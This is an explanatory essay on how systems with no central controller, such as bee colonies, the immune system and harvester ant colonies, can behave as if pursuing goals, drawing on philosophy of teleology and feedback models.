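# Distributed intelligence without a central controller: how many interacting parts can pursue goals

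## What it means for a system with no controller to have a goal

A honeybee colony is a distributed system of thousands of workers that act on local information, and no bee directs all the others. Yet the colony keeps its brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae near the middle of the nest) at a nearly steady temperature. Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues (2021), in *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat*, put the range at 32–36°C, within which young bees develop quickly and evenly. According to *Drone and Worker Brood Microclimates Are Regulated Differentially in Honey Bees*, workers in a cold nest tense their thorax muscles to make heat and press themselves against the brood cells. In a hot nest they fan their wings, spread water so that it evaporates, and shield the comb from the heat source.

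A honeybee colony seems to be trying to keep its brood at about 35°C, but it is hard to say what is doing the trying. The colony has no central controller, meaning a part that receives information about the whole system and issues commands to the rest. The queen lays the eggs but does not direct the heating. Immune systems, ant colonies, regenerating flatworms and groups of AI agents raise the same difficulty, because each can behave as if it had a goal without any part being in charge.

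A stable temperature is weak evidence that a system has a goal. Harrison, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Limits and mechanisms of honey bee colonial thermoregulation in the heat*, enclosed 15 hives in plastic and blew in hot air until the air around them reached about 50°C. They stopped when the brood centre reached 38°C, a temperature that kills every pupa exposed to it throughout development. This took a median of 4.5 hours. By then the air outside the hive had warmed by 20°C, the edge of the nest by 10°C and the brood centre by only 2.5°C. The workers had clearly responded: they fanned at the entrance, in most colonies they hung in clusters outside, and the colony's oxygen consumption fell by about half. But the researchers estimated that 76% of the protection came from honey and wax absorbing heat, and another 14% from the bees' own bodies absorbing it. Lower metabolism supplied 7% and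 extra evaporation 3%. So a hive stays cool on a hot afternoon mostly because its contents passively absorb heat. To find out whether the colony has anything like a goal, we have to look at what it does when conditions change.

### One thermostat, then three

Feedback occurs when the effect of a system's action changes what the system does later. A room thermostat relies on negative feedback, which corrects a change. When the room cools below the setting, the heater comes on, and the resulting warmth switches it off again. Positive feedback amplifies a change. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks it up again, so the sound grows into a loud howl within a second.

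With one thermostat there is no mystery about the goal, because somebody can read it off the dial. Now take a large hall with three separate units, each able to heat and to cool, and each with its own thermostat. Different people have set them to 18, 19 and 23°C. Suppose that each unit adds or removes one kilowatt for every degree between its setting and the air, and that the walls leak 0.2 kilowatts for every degree of difference from outdoors. The hall settles where these flows cancel:

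hall temperature = (18 + 19 + 23 + 0.2 × outdoor temperature) / 3.2

When it is 12°C outside, the hall settles at 19.5°C. The unit set to 23°C heats, the other two cool, and the surplus heat escapes through the walls. If the outdoor temperature drops by 16 degrees, the temperature in the hall drops by one. Anyone who experimented on the hall would correctly conclude that it regulates its temperature, but no unit is set to 19.5°C. If someone switches off the unit set to 23°C on the milder day, the hall regulates itself just as before, but around 17.9°C, although the other two settings haven't changed. The units also use much of their power counteracting one another, a kind of conflict between goals that the mathematician Lee Segel thought normal in the immune system.

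Human body temperature may work much like the hall. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (2017), the physiologist Luca Imeri describes how he used to teach that a centre in the brain compares body temperature with a set point and commands the responses, until he came across the work of Andrej Romanovsky. On Romanovsky's account, the responses belong to separate loops of sensors, nerves and effectors, which share some components but have their own thresholds. The body temperature that they all affect coordinates them. Their different thresholds also set the order of the responses without any command. A small chill is enough to narrow the blood vessels, which uses little energy, while shivering uses more and starts later. The resulting temperature is a "balance point", and fever moves it by shifting the thresholds. A 2026 review, *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, likewise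 warns that the phrase "set point" is misleading if it suggests a single fixed target.

Limited evidence suggests that beehives have the same arrangement. *The Weak Worker Hypothesis* reports that when hot air was blown into two colonies, the first bees to fan were those with the lowest tolerance of heat. If the pattern holds in more colonies, differences between workers could have the same effect as differences between thermostats in the hall. A few bees would fan early, others would join as the nest got hotter, and the response would grow with the need without any bee measuring it.

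### Purpose as feedback

Purpose had a poor reputation in science because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) replaced the future cause with a present error. They argued that a purposeful system is steered by the difference between its current state and its goal state. Their model was a torpedo that homes in on its target. A clock does not qualify, because its hands do not move towards a final condition. Nor does a gun, because although people may use it for a purpose, it can just as well be fired at random. They also counted as purposeful some acts too quick for correction, such as a snake's strike at a frog, where signals from the target launch the movement but nothing adjusts it on the way.

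Rosenblueth and colleagues also saw how feedback control can fail. Suppose a machine that follows a moving light turns too far each time it corrects its course. Each overshoot produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction, so the swings widen and the machine misses the light. At the frequency of those swings, the feedback has become positive. They compared this with patients whose cerebellum is damaged. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Distributed systems always run a similar risk, because signals take time to spread from part to part and corrections can come too late.

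Their definition has a weakness, which they admitted. They described purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a determined interpreter can see a goal in almost anything. William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) supplies a way to check the interpretation, which is to see whether the system finds another route when its path is blocked. James observed that iron filings fly to a magnet much as Romeo goes to Juliet, as long as nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog swims down again and around the rim.

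The test for every case that follows is therefore to disturb the system, if possible by blocking the route it was taking, and see whether it reaches the same outcome by another route. James took success as a mark of mind, but the test doesn't depend on that conclusion. An experimenter can also disturb the system's own parts. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. James reported that after an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead.

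A ball rolling downhill does not have the goal of reaching the valley, even if it gets to the bottom. If it rolls into a hollow halfway down, it stays there, because it would have to move uphill to get out, and nothing in the ball responds to how far it still is from the valley.

A ball in a bowl is a harder case. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there if nudged. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had named two features of goal-directed systems, plasticity (reaching the goal from many starting points and by different paths) and persistence (holding to it despite disturbance), and the ball appears to have both. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts that Nagel had to add a further, rather obscure condition to exclude such cases. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, count the ball as goal-directed. They hold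 that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that gravity guides the ball as a food gradient guides a bacterium, though the ball has very little internal structure for gravity to work through. They may be right, but the ball and the bacterium still behave differently in the version of the test that blocks the route. A ridge glued across the side of the bowl stops the ball, whereas an obstacle delays a bacterium more often than it stops it, because the bacterium keeps breaking off its run, tumbling, and setting out in a new direction.

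The honey in a hive is like the ball. It absorbs heat while it is cooler than its surroundings, but once it has warmed, it has no other way to control the nest's temperature. Harrison and colleagues point out that it then keeps heating the nest after sundown. The workers do have other methods. On a cool night, they keep the brood warm while letting the edge of the nest cool by several degrees. So the colony passes the test, within limits, even though passive heat storage provided most of the cooling on a hot day.

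Passing the test is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't define it. A salmon may swim for home even when its native stream has dried up, so no error signal can come from the goal. Okasha also stresses that behaviour doesn't settle which outcome is the goal, since a system that reliably produces one result will reliably produce others along with it. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, adds that attempts to specify what the system would do in other circumstances tend to face counterexamples or turn out circular or trivial. Lee and McShea have proposed quantitative measures of goal-directedness while the search for a definition continues.

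### Function, representation, attribution

"The colony's goal is to keep its brood warm" can be a claim about what the colony's behaviour is for, what is inside the colony, or how best to predict what the colony does. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

A function is what something evolved to do, or what a designer made it to do. Many things have a function but no goal. Okasha's example is a stag's antlers, which are for something but do not pursue anything. Even when a behaviour has both, they can differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down through the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Artificial lamps will also shift them, so by the disturbance test constant light is the goal. But the behaviour evolved because of a different benefit that goes along with light. The philosopher Larry Wright thought this benefit was a constant supply of oxygen;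 Okasha considers escape from predators more likely.

To represent a goal, a system needs an inner state that stands for the outcome and helps to bring it about. A thermostat's dial is arguably a simple case, since the device compares its setting with the room's temperature. The hall with three units has no such state for 19.5°C. Outward behaviour is a poor guide to whether a system has one. *Portia*, a hunting spider, makes long detours to its prey, often losing sight of it on the way, and seems to survey the ground before it sets off. Experiments have shown that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view rather than a planned route.

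The remaining claim is that it is useful to describe a system as having a goal, whatever is inside it. *True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), gives the best-known account of when this works. It distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Anybody can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether the clock has a spring or a battery, but if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, the prediction has to come from physics. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent that will act on the beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Against a chess computer, this narrows dozens of legal moves to a handful worth considering.

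One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replied that this description gives us no new predictions, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit. A thermostat is a marginal case. People who do not understand the mechanism may find it useful to say that the device "thinks" the room is cold, but an engineer does not need to, and the same device connected to other equipment would regulate the water in a tank.

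Dennett argued that describing a system by its goals can capture something real that even an observer with complete physical knowledge would miss. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone. They would miss that a broker can place the same order for shares with indefinitely many different finger movements, and that the market responds to the order. So although we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, how well it predicts is a matter of fact. The same argument applies to the hive. A different set of workers could do tonight's heating with the same effect on the brood, and a bee-by-bee description would leave out that regularity. Dennett also held that any system whose behavior the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, but one can use the stance without accepting that claim.

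Explaining behavior by goals has drawbacks. Okasha remarks that explaining the spider *Portia* by beliefs and desires would hinder our understanding of how it finds its way. Similarly, saying that "the colony wants its brood at 35°C" lets us correctly predict that workers will warm a cold nest, but it doesn't help us predict that new wax will fail at around 50°C and drop hot honey on the workers, as happened in several of the heated hives.

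### How much control is central

A system can lack a central controller to different degrees. In *Grounding cognition*, the philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich (2021) distinguish the mechanisms that do an organism's work, such as building proteins or turning a flagellum, from those that control when and how the work happens. In a strict hierarchy, each controller is under a higher one, up to a single controller at the top. Bechtel and Bich argue that living things mostly have a heterarchy instead, in which several semi-independent controllers act on the same mechanism and no higher controller resolves conflicts between them. Conflicting signals often combine into one action only at a low level.

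Bechtel and Bich use bacteria to show that a controller can influence much of a system without being in charge of it. In some cyanobacteria, a chemical clock made of three proteins tracks the time of day and adjusts the activity of about 170 genes. It keeps running for at least two weeks in constant light. Other mechanisms, which respond to nutrients and toxins, also affect gene activity, and the clock does not control them. At a smaller scale, a single enzyme can speed up or slow down a reaction depending on which molecule has bound to it. Bechtel and Bich say that the enzyme applies a norm that it embodies in its structure but does not represent.

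They also explain why evolution should produce such tangles. A new controller that acts locally can fix one problem with little risk to everything that already works, much as a programmer patches old code instead of rewriting it. Controllers added one at a time in this way rarely form a hierarchy. Evolution does sometimes add mechanisms with a broad reach. A net of neurons makes the bell of a jellyfish contract as one, and centres in the vertebrate brain coordinate the local circuits that move each limb, though those circuits go on making decisions of their own. Human institutions such as armies and companies are less centralised than their charts show, because people in the middle often act on their own.

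It matters, then, how much any one part of a system can find out about the rest, how many other parts it can influence, and whether they can act against it. A queen bee has very little of this kind of power over temperature. When Harrison and colleagues heated one colony for too long, more than 90% of the adults left the hive. The queen stayed in the brood nest, which was at 42°C, and died within a week.

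## How the immune system balances killing pathogens against harming the body

The immune system has no part that resembles a central controller. It consists of trillions of cells, most of which respond only to the molecules that touch them. Lee Segel described it as "entirely distributed (to first approximation)" in *The immune system as a prototype of autonomous decentralized systems* (1997). Yet it clears most infections within days or weeks, including those caused by microbes new to the body.

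### From a loose match to a tight one

Lymphocytes, white blood cells that each carry many copies of a single receptor, do much of this work. The receptor binds to molecules with a certain range of shapes, called its antigens, some more tightly than others. Lymphocytes called B cells can release their receptors into the blood as antibodies, which stick to a pathogen (a harmful microbe, such as a virus) and mark it for destruction. Lymphocytes called T cells keep their receptors on their surface. Killer T cells destroy infected cells, while helper T cells release signals that affect what other immune cells do.

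In *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems* (2005), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a simplified account of how lymphocytes find a pathogen and get better at binding it. Only B cells do both, because T cells do not mutate their receptors.

Before there is any infection, the body makes about ten million new lymphocytes a day, and each one shuffles its receptor genes at random. So many different receptors are in circulation that almost any pathogen will run into a cell that binds it at least loosely.

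A lymphocyte becomes active once enough of its receptors have bound strongly and it has received activating signals from other lymphocytes that have bound something similar. It then moves to a lymph node and divides rapidly. The daughter cells copy their receptor genes with many errors, so their receptors differ slightly from the mother cell's. The lymph node holds captured pathogen molecules, and daughters that fail to bind them soon die. The others return to the blood. Those that meet the pathogen and bind it go back to a lymph node and produce more mutated daughters. The cells that bind most tightly leave the most offspring, so binding improves each round.

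Immunologists call the multiplication of cells whose receptors happen to fit a pathogen "clonal selection", and the improvement in fit "affinity maturation". Together they amount to natural selection inside one body. Receptors improve without any cell needing information about what a better one would look like, because cells with worse receptors die or leave fewer descendants.

This process does well when tested by blocking its usual route. If a virus returns with a changed coat, the old antibodies may no longer stick to it. The same cycle then starts from other lymphocytes and produces different antibodies. We still can't tell from this which outcome the system is pursuing, and the obvious answers are wrong.

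### Why Segel rejected a top-level goal

The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to signs of danger, rather than attacking whatever is foreign. In *The Real Function of the Immune System*, she says that she learned the second view as a student and later abandoned it. If the body learns what counts as "self" around the time of birth, then the changes of puberty and breastfeeding should provoke an attack, and in most people they don't. Irun Cohen and Sol Efroni (2019), in *The Immune System Computes the State of the Body*, point to other exceptions. The immune system tolerates foreign bacteria that we depend on, destroys some of the body's own cells when they age or turn cancerous, and helps to heal wounds.

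Immune attacks on pathogens also damage the body. Killer T cells destroy some healthy cells along with infected ones, and inflammation injures the tissue around it. A good response therefore has to keep the combined damage from the infection and the response low, not just kill pathogens. But no cell measures that total. A lymphocyte in the lung does not detect damage in the liver, and even in the lung it responds only to what its own receptors detect.

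Segel concluded that the immune system has no single top-level goal. Jason Brownlee (2007) explains Segel's reasons in *Autonomous Distributed Control in the Immune System Using Diffuse Feedback*. First, such a goal is hard to define. The system might minimise the average damage across tissues, the worst damage to any one of them (since a single failed organ can kill), or some mixture that favours certain organs. Second, evolution did not work from a specification, and Segel saw no good reason to think that it had optimised anything. Third, the system runs without any mechanism that compares the whole body's state with an overall target.

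I don't think these reasons are equally strong.

The lack of an exact formula doesn't rule out a goal, since a person can want a good holiday without being able to say how much rain would cancel out how much good food. The argument from evolution doesn't rule out a function, since a heart is for pumping blood even if a better heart is possible. The absence of any comparison with an overall target is stronger evidence against a goal. Like the hall with three thermostats, the immune system seems to have no internal state that represents the outcome it reaches.

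Segel proposed several small goals for the immune system instead of one: to kill harmful pathogens, avoid harming the body's own tissue, and save energy. These goals are short-term and local, so nearby signals can carry information about them. They also conflict, because a stronger attack kills more pathogens but harms more tissue and uses more energy.

Segel used the term "diffuse feedback" for the way cells reconcile competing goals. Many imprecise local signals adjust the behaviour of many cells towards several goals at once, unlike the single feedback loop of a thermostat. In the immune system, most of these signals are cytokines, small proteins that cells release and detect. Segel thought of cytokines as a way of spreading information about what each cell is doing, although immunologists had usually described them as a command network. The effect of a signal on a neighbouring cell depends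 on that cell's type. Depending on the signals it receives, a cell may divide, move, attack, release signals of its own or die.

Later work supports parts of this picture. According to the 2022 review *Cytokine Storm*, cytokines normally break down too quickly to act far from the inflamed spot, which keeps the information local. Segel also thought cells respond more to collections of signals than to single ones. *Inflammation-driven immune reprogramming in sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes analyses suggesting the same in sepsis, where the response to an infection damages the body's organs. Particular combinations of cytokines appear to shift the state of immune cells, sometimes abruptly once they cross a threshold.

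### Adjusting the strength of the attack

Segel and Bar-Or (1999) built mathematical models of diffuse feedback in *On the Role of Feedback in Promoting Conflicting Goals*, and Brownlee describes four of them in words. Two of these four concern effector cells, the immune cells that carry out an attack. These cells release a chemical that kills pathogens but also harms the body.

In Model A, the cells release the chemical at a fixed rate, suited to a pathogen of a certain virulence. If the pathogen is milder, the chemical does needless damage, and if it is more virulent, the response is too weak to keep the pathogen from damaging the body.

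In Model B, the cells adjust their release rate using two chemical signals. One indicates harm to the body from any cause, and the other indicates that pathogens are dying. The cells need both because the harm could come from either the pathogen or the response, and the dying pathogen may not have been dangerous. Together, the signals can indicate whether the cells are killing something harmful and should release more, or are mainly hurting the body and should release less.

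A simple illustration, which is not one of Segel and Bar-Or's models, shows how a cell could find the best rate without measuring the total harm. Let *v* be the pathogen's virulence, *s* the rate at which the cell secretes its chemical, and *c* the harm that each unit of secretion does to the body. Suppose that

total harm = v/s + cs

At secretion level s, the total damage is v/s + cs. The first term is the damage from the pathogen, which falls as secretion rises, and the second is the damage from the response. If the cell secretes more while the pathogen is doing more of the damage, and less while the chemical is, it settles where v/s = cs, which means s = √(v/c). This value minimizes the total damage, since the slope of the total, −v/s² + c, is zero there.

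With c = 1, a cell at a site where v = 4 settles at s = 2, and the total harm is 4. At a site where v = 16, a cell following the same rule settles at s = 4, and the total harm is 8. If the tissue at the second site were four times as fragile (c = 4), the cell would settle at s = 2. The cell has no information about which organ it is in, but an observer might conclude that the immune system gives special protection to delicate organs.

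The benefit of feedback depends on how much virulence varies between sites. For the sites with v = 4 and v = 16, the best single fixed rate is about 3.2, which causes only 5% more total harm than the flexible rule. If virulence ranges from 1 to 100, the best fixed rate causes 29% more, and most of the excess falls on the site with the mild infection.

The two harms are equal at the minimum only because of the form of this equation. If damage from the pathogen fell as v/s² instead, the harm from the response would be twice the harm from the pathogen at the minimum. With v = 4 and c = 1, the best rate would be 2, but a cell that balanced the two harms would stop at about 1.6. To reach the best rate, it would have to respond more strongly to one signal than to the other. The rule also leaves out harm elsewhere in the body. If microbes escape and infect another organ, the signals at the original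 site do not include that damage.

### Selecting the better cell type

The other two models address the problem of crediting the right cells for a kill. Suppose that two types of effector cell, E and F, attack the same pathogen, and E is better at killing it. Each kill releases a chemical that makes nearby effector cells multiply, but the chemical carries no information about which type made the kill. Segel and Bar-Or showed that location can supply this information.

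In Model C, most E cells start in one compartment and most F cells in another. More pathogens die where E is common, so more of the chemical builds up there and E multiplies faster.

A made-up example shows why the separation matters. If each E cell produces two units of the chemical and each F cell produces one, a compartment with 90 E cells and 10 F cells produces 190 units, and a compartment with 10 E cells and 90 F cells produces 110. The average E cell is then exposed to 182 units and the average F cell to 118. If the cells are mixed evenly, every cell is exposed to 150 units and E loses its advantage. Even when the cells are separated, the few F cells that live among the E cells benefit from their neighbours' higher output.

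Model C depends on how the cells start out, and it works less well when the chemical drifts between compartments. Model D adds helper cells that move towards the chemical and deliver the signal to multiply. These helpers gather where killing is going well, and some leave the other compartment to get there. E therefore gets more help and F gets less, although nothing identifies F as the worse type.

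### Which of Segel's signals exist

Model B used a single signal for harm, whether the pathogen or the immune response caused it. Segel later proposed a separate signal for each kind of harm, along with the signal for successful kills. He expected successful kills and harm from pathogens to strengthen the response nearby, and harm from the response itself to weaken it. In 2005, Mitchell wrote that nobody had definitively identified these signals. Segel did have a candidate for the signal of harm from the response, sugar molecules called trisulfated disaccharides, which inflamed tissue produces and which damp down the immune response around them.

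Immunologists now know of molecules that partly serve as the signal Segel wanted for harm done by pathogens. Ukogu, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Design principles of the cytotoxic CD8+ T-cell response*, note that cells dying in an uncontrolled way can release danger-associated molecular patterns, which promote inflammation. However, injury can also cause such deaths without any infection.

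The signals that restrain the immune system seem to respond partly to how active it is, which is an imperfect measure of how much it has damaged the body. When killer T cells destroy other cells, the result is a mixture of cytokines, some of which promote inflammation and some of which, including IL-10 and TGF-β, reduce it. According to the 2026 review *The "cytokine storm" in infection and sepsis*, activated macrophages (immune cells that engulf microbes and debris) and regulatory T cells (which restrain other T cells) also release these two.

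The signal for successful kills is the hardest to match with a known molecule, and Ukogu and colleagues' results raise doubts about the role that Segel gave it. They modelled killer T cells as feedback controllers with three inputs: the amount of antigen, the harm done by the infection, and the harm done by the response, which included both the infected and the healthy cells that the T cells killed. They did not fix in advance whether each input would speed up or slow down the response. They simulated 4.8 million designs, which differed in their sensitivity to each input and in how fast T cells activated, matured and died without any input, and looked for those that lost the fewest body cells over 30 days.

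In the best designs for infections that multiply, the response signal acted as a brake, which agrees with Segel about self-harm. But the same signal also reflected successful kills, so these T cells slowed down partly because they were succeeding, whereas Segel expected success to speed them up. The model doesn't settle whether success should speed up or slow down the response, because it never tested a separate signal for kills.

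The comparison gives a clearer idea of when feedback is useful. Many fixed designs did almost as well as the best flexible ones against infections that spread slowly from cell to cell, but much worse against fast-spreading infections. The best design against antigens that do not multiply, such as allergens or molecules resembling the body's own, hardly responded to signals and was set to keep the immune response small.

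Since a T cell may face any of these, Ukogu and colleagues also looked for designs that compromise between dangerous infections and harmless antigens. Up to a point, T cells could do much less damage in response to harmless antigens with little loss of protection. Beyond that point, each further reduction in damage meant losing a lot of protection. Designs near the turning point resembled real T cells in several ways. In mice, for example, a T-cell population grows by a larger factor when it starts from fewer cells. The simulated populations did too, but the effect was weaker. To match how growth varies with the antigen, the researchers had to make the simulated cells a tenth as sensitive to harm from the infection.

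The model has the sort of overall objective that Segel thought nobody could define, but it is not strong evidence against him because the researchers chose that objective themselves. It counts dead cells, so a lost neuron counts the same as a lost skin cell. The researchers also had to choose how much weight to give each kind of threat, and they acknowledge that the immune system's true objective may be unknowable. The results show that local feedback can produce nearly optimal behaviour for a given objective, even though no cell contains a representation of it.

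### How many cells settle on one response

Cohen describes the immune system as a computer with no central processor. In his paper with Efroni, each cell turns signals from its surroundings into outputs, such as antibodies or cytokines, and together the cells "compute" whether the body is healthy, injured or infected. Cohen and Efroni define computation as any ordered transformation of input into output, which is so broad that we learn little from calling the immune system a computer. Their account of how the cells combine their outputs is more informative.

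A single T cell cannot deal with an infection. T cells take about 10 hours to double, so even 19 divisions, the most that Ukogu and colleagues cite for killer T cells, would take about eight days. Cohen and Efroni stress that immune cells also respond to the state of their neighbours. A few cells that detect an antigen activate many others that don't, and most of the lymphocytes at an inflamed site are these bystanders. Through the same process, regulatory T cells that make up only a few percent of the group can shift the response from attack towards healing. Their influence is wide, but each still reacts to its own surroundings, so they are not a central controller.

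*Quorum sensing via dynamic cytokine signaling comprehensively explains divergent patterns* (Schrom, Levin and Graham, 2020) models one such collective decision, in which helper T cells develop into one of several types. Th1 cells help to fight microbes that live inside the body's cells, and Th2 cells help to fight larger parasites outside them, such as worms. Antigen-presenting cells carry pieces of the invader to a lymph node and signal which type the helper cells should become. But antigen-presenting cells are rare, they may send conflicting signals when the body has two infections, and some parasites can make them send the wrong signal.

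Experiments had shown that many helper cells become hybrids of Th1 and Th2 when they receive conflicting signals in a dish, but in a living animal with two infections, they often all commit to one type. Schrom and colleagues suspected that crowding explained the difference, since a dish holds about a million cells per millilitre and a lymph node about a billion.

The model follows four molecules. Inside each cell, one protein promotes the Th1 type and another promotes Th2. Each protein boosts its own production and suppresses the other. Th1 and Th2 cells also release different cytokines, which have similar effects on neighbouring cells. Cytokines build up as crowding increases, because cells release more into each unit of space while removal speeds up less. Part of that removal is natural decay, which does not depend on the number of cells.

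At the cell density of a laboratory dish, the model produced a mixture of Th1 cells, Th2 cells and hybrids. When the researchers removed the cytokine signals, most cells became purely Th1 or purely Th2, independently of their neighbours. Both results matched earlier experiments. At the density of a lymph node, the mixture became unstable and the whole group committed to one type. This is a quorum effect, in which the behaviour of a group changes above a certain density of cells.

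The commitment is hard to undo. In one simulation, six antigen-presenting cells gave the instruction for Th1 and four for Th2, and the helper cells settled on Th1. The researchers then raised the number of antigen-presenting cells to 1,000, with all the added cells giving the instruction for Th2. The helper cells switched only if the added cells arrived within about 20 hours. This resistance to switching could protect the body from a parasite that corrupts the instructions late in an infection, but it could also leave the helper cells stuck with the wrong response when a new infection arrives.

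Random variation between cells can help a group leave a state it is stuck in, much as shaking can free a ball from a hollow. With a moderate amount of variation, the simulated group did not respond to brief changes in its instructions but eventually followed lasting ones. It switched at random when there was too much variation. The benefit of variation depends on Schrom and colleagues' assumption that brief changes come from parasites and lasting ones from real infections.

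Other researchers have found that cell density affects how killer T cells multiply and how quickly helper T cells form memory cells. When Schrom and colleagues published their model, there was still no direct evidence that helper cells become Th1 or Th2 in this way. They also acknowledged that helper cells in living animals do not always all become the same type.

### When the feedback goes wrong

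Brownlee lists allergy and autoimmune disease among the ways diffuse feedback can fail. In an allergy, the immune system attacks something harmless, such as pollen. In the earlier illustration, *v* is then zero, so the best secretion rate is also zero and any response only does damage. But if the cell receives signals that falsely indicate a virulence of 16, its usual rule for balancing harms will lead it to settle at a rate of 4, as it would for a real infection.

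In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, which can turn a correcting feedback into an amplifying one. During an infection, damage signals attract more immune cells, which kill the pathogen and so remove the source of the damage. When the target is healthy tissue, the attack itself causes damage, and the resulting signals can attract still more cells. The target also persists, because the body keeps producing it.

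Several safeguards make harm to the body less likely. The body eliminates many developing lymphocytes that bind strongly to its own molecules. Nicole Pagane, in *Intercellular Communication in the Adaptive Immune System*, describes recent work on another safeguard, a local feedback circuit between cells that removes self-reactive immune cells in the tissues. Ukogu and colleagues' results suggest why some risk remains. A T cell that barely responds to signals is safest when it meets harmless antigens, but it would do badly against a fast-spreading virus.

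Restraints on the immune response can also fail during an infection. In a cytokine storm, immune cells release so much cytokine that the response damages organs. *The "cytokine storm" in infection and sepsis* attributes this partly to a failure of the negative feedback that IL-10, TGF-β and regulatory T cells normally provide. When an infection spreads through the body, cytokines that usually act near one wound can also build up in the blood and act far away from it.

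*Inflammation-driven immune reprogramming in sepsis* reports that patients often arrive with both extremely high cytokine levels and signs of a suppressed immune system. The same early flood of signals can keep some cells inflamed while suppressing others, and many of the lymphocytes that patients need to fight the infection die. Turning down the whole immune system would therefore not necessarily help them.

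## How ant colonies share out work and choose paths

Ants are easier to study individually than lymphocytes because biologists can mark an ant with paint, follow it for days, or remove it to see how the others react. Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford University, has studied seed-eating red harvester ants this way for decades in the New Mexico desert. A mature colony has about 10,000 workers, which live for up to a year, and one queen, who can live for 20 to 30 years. As in a beehive, the queen doesn't direct the work.

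Some workers forage, while others patrol, maintain the nest, or sort the refuse pile, called the midden. The number of ants at each job changes with conditions, although no ant keeps count.

### What ants learn by bumping into each other

When two ants meet, they touch each other with their antennae and smell the waxy coating on each other's bodies. The smell depends on the work an ant has been doing. Mitchell explains that an idle ant that meets many maintenance workers is more likely to take up maintenance, and a maintenance worker that meets many foragers carrying seeds is more likely to start foraging. Ants also respond to the work itself, so an idle ant that comes across a foreign object near the nest may start clearing up without meeting another ant.

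*Encounter rate and task allocation in harvester ants* (Gordon and Mehdiabadi, 1999) reports on contacts between ants in laboratory colonies. Ants doing other jobs were more likely to start midden work, which includes sorting the colony's refuse, when they had been meeting midden workers often. This doesn't prove that the meetings caused the switch, because an ant near the midden meets more midden workers and also finds more refuse to sort.

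Greene and Gordon got around this problem in another experiment by faking contacts. Each morning, the foragers wait inside the nest until the patrollers have gone out and come back. The researchers kept the patrollers out and dropped in glass beads carrying an extract of the patrollers' coating. Foragers left the nest when the beads arrived once every ten seconds, but not when they arrived more slowly. So the foragers were responding to the rate of contact, and the smell was enough without a patroller. Rock ants also use contact rates to choose a nest.

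Ants that meet midden workers can become midden workers themselves. This positive feedback doesn't send the whole colony to the midden, because the refuse runs out and contacts with ants doing other jobs draw workers away.

In *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, Gordon (2015) argues that "division of labor" is a misleading name for this process because it suggests that each ant is inherently specialised in one task. Gordon argues that an ant that forages today will probably forage tomorrow mainly because it stays in the same surroundings. If a colony loses its foragers, other ants can replace them. But *Division of labor increases with colony size in the harvester ant*, which studied a related species, found that workers in older, larger colonies were more specialised. This could still result from steady contacts rather than built-in differences, but it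 suggests that workers in a large colony move between jobs less freely than those in a small one.

### The toothpick experiments

Gordon placed toothpicks around harvester ant nests, and more ants took up nest maintenance and carried the toothpicks away. In other experiments, she blocked the foraging trails or created a disturbance that the patrollers tried to repel. Each disturbance directly affected only one group of workers, but the other groups changed their activity too, because they were now meeting different ants. Gordon describes the results in *Your brain has more in common with an ant colony*, an essay republished by the World Economic Forum.

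Gordon disturbed the colonies repeatedly for a few days, and after she stopped, they kept behaving as if the disturbance were still going on. Ants had changed jobs and moved to other parts of the nest, and the old pattern of contacts took time to return. The colonies' behaviour therefore depended on past events, even though no individual ant needed to remember them.

The toothpicks brought out extra maintenance workers more reliably in older colonies than in younger ones. This puzzled Gordon at first, because the workers in an old colony are no older than those in a young one. But a colony grows from about 2,000 workers at two years old to about 10,000 at five, and Mitchell reports Gordon's explanation that ants in a larger colony get a better sample of what the others are doing.

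If a fifth of the active ants are doing maintenance, an ant that meets ten others has about an 11% chance of meeting no maintenance workers, and it will then behave as if nobody were doing the job. If it meets 50 others, the chance is about 1 in 70,000. This explanation works only if ants in large colonies have more contacts. The number of contacts depends on how crowded the ants are rather than on how many there are, so a colony with five times as many ants in five times as much space might gain nothing from its size.

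Larger colonies should be steadier even if each ant's information is no better. If 100 idle ants each have a 10% chance of switching to maintenance, about 10 will switch, typically give or take 3, or 30%. With 500 idle ants, about 50 will switch, and the typical variation is 13%. We can't tell from the toothpick results alone how much of the steadiness comes from better sampling and how much from this averaging.

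Gordon's essay adds that as the disturbance got worse, older colonies were more likely to concentrate on foraging, while younger colonies reacted more and more to it. Older colonies respond more consistently, rather than simply more strongly, and a large enough disturbance seems to make them prioritize foraging.

### How returning foragers send others out

Many ant species lay scent trails to food, but harvester ants don't. Wind and floods scatter the seeds they eat, and one ant can carry a seed home alone, so leading others to where it found one would help little. Instead, the colony has to adjust how many ants are out searching.

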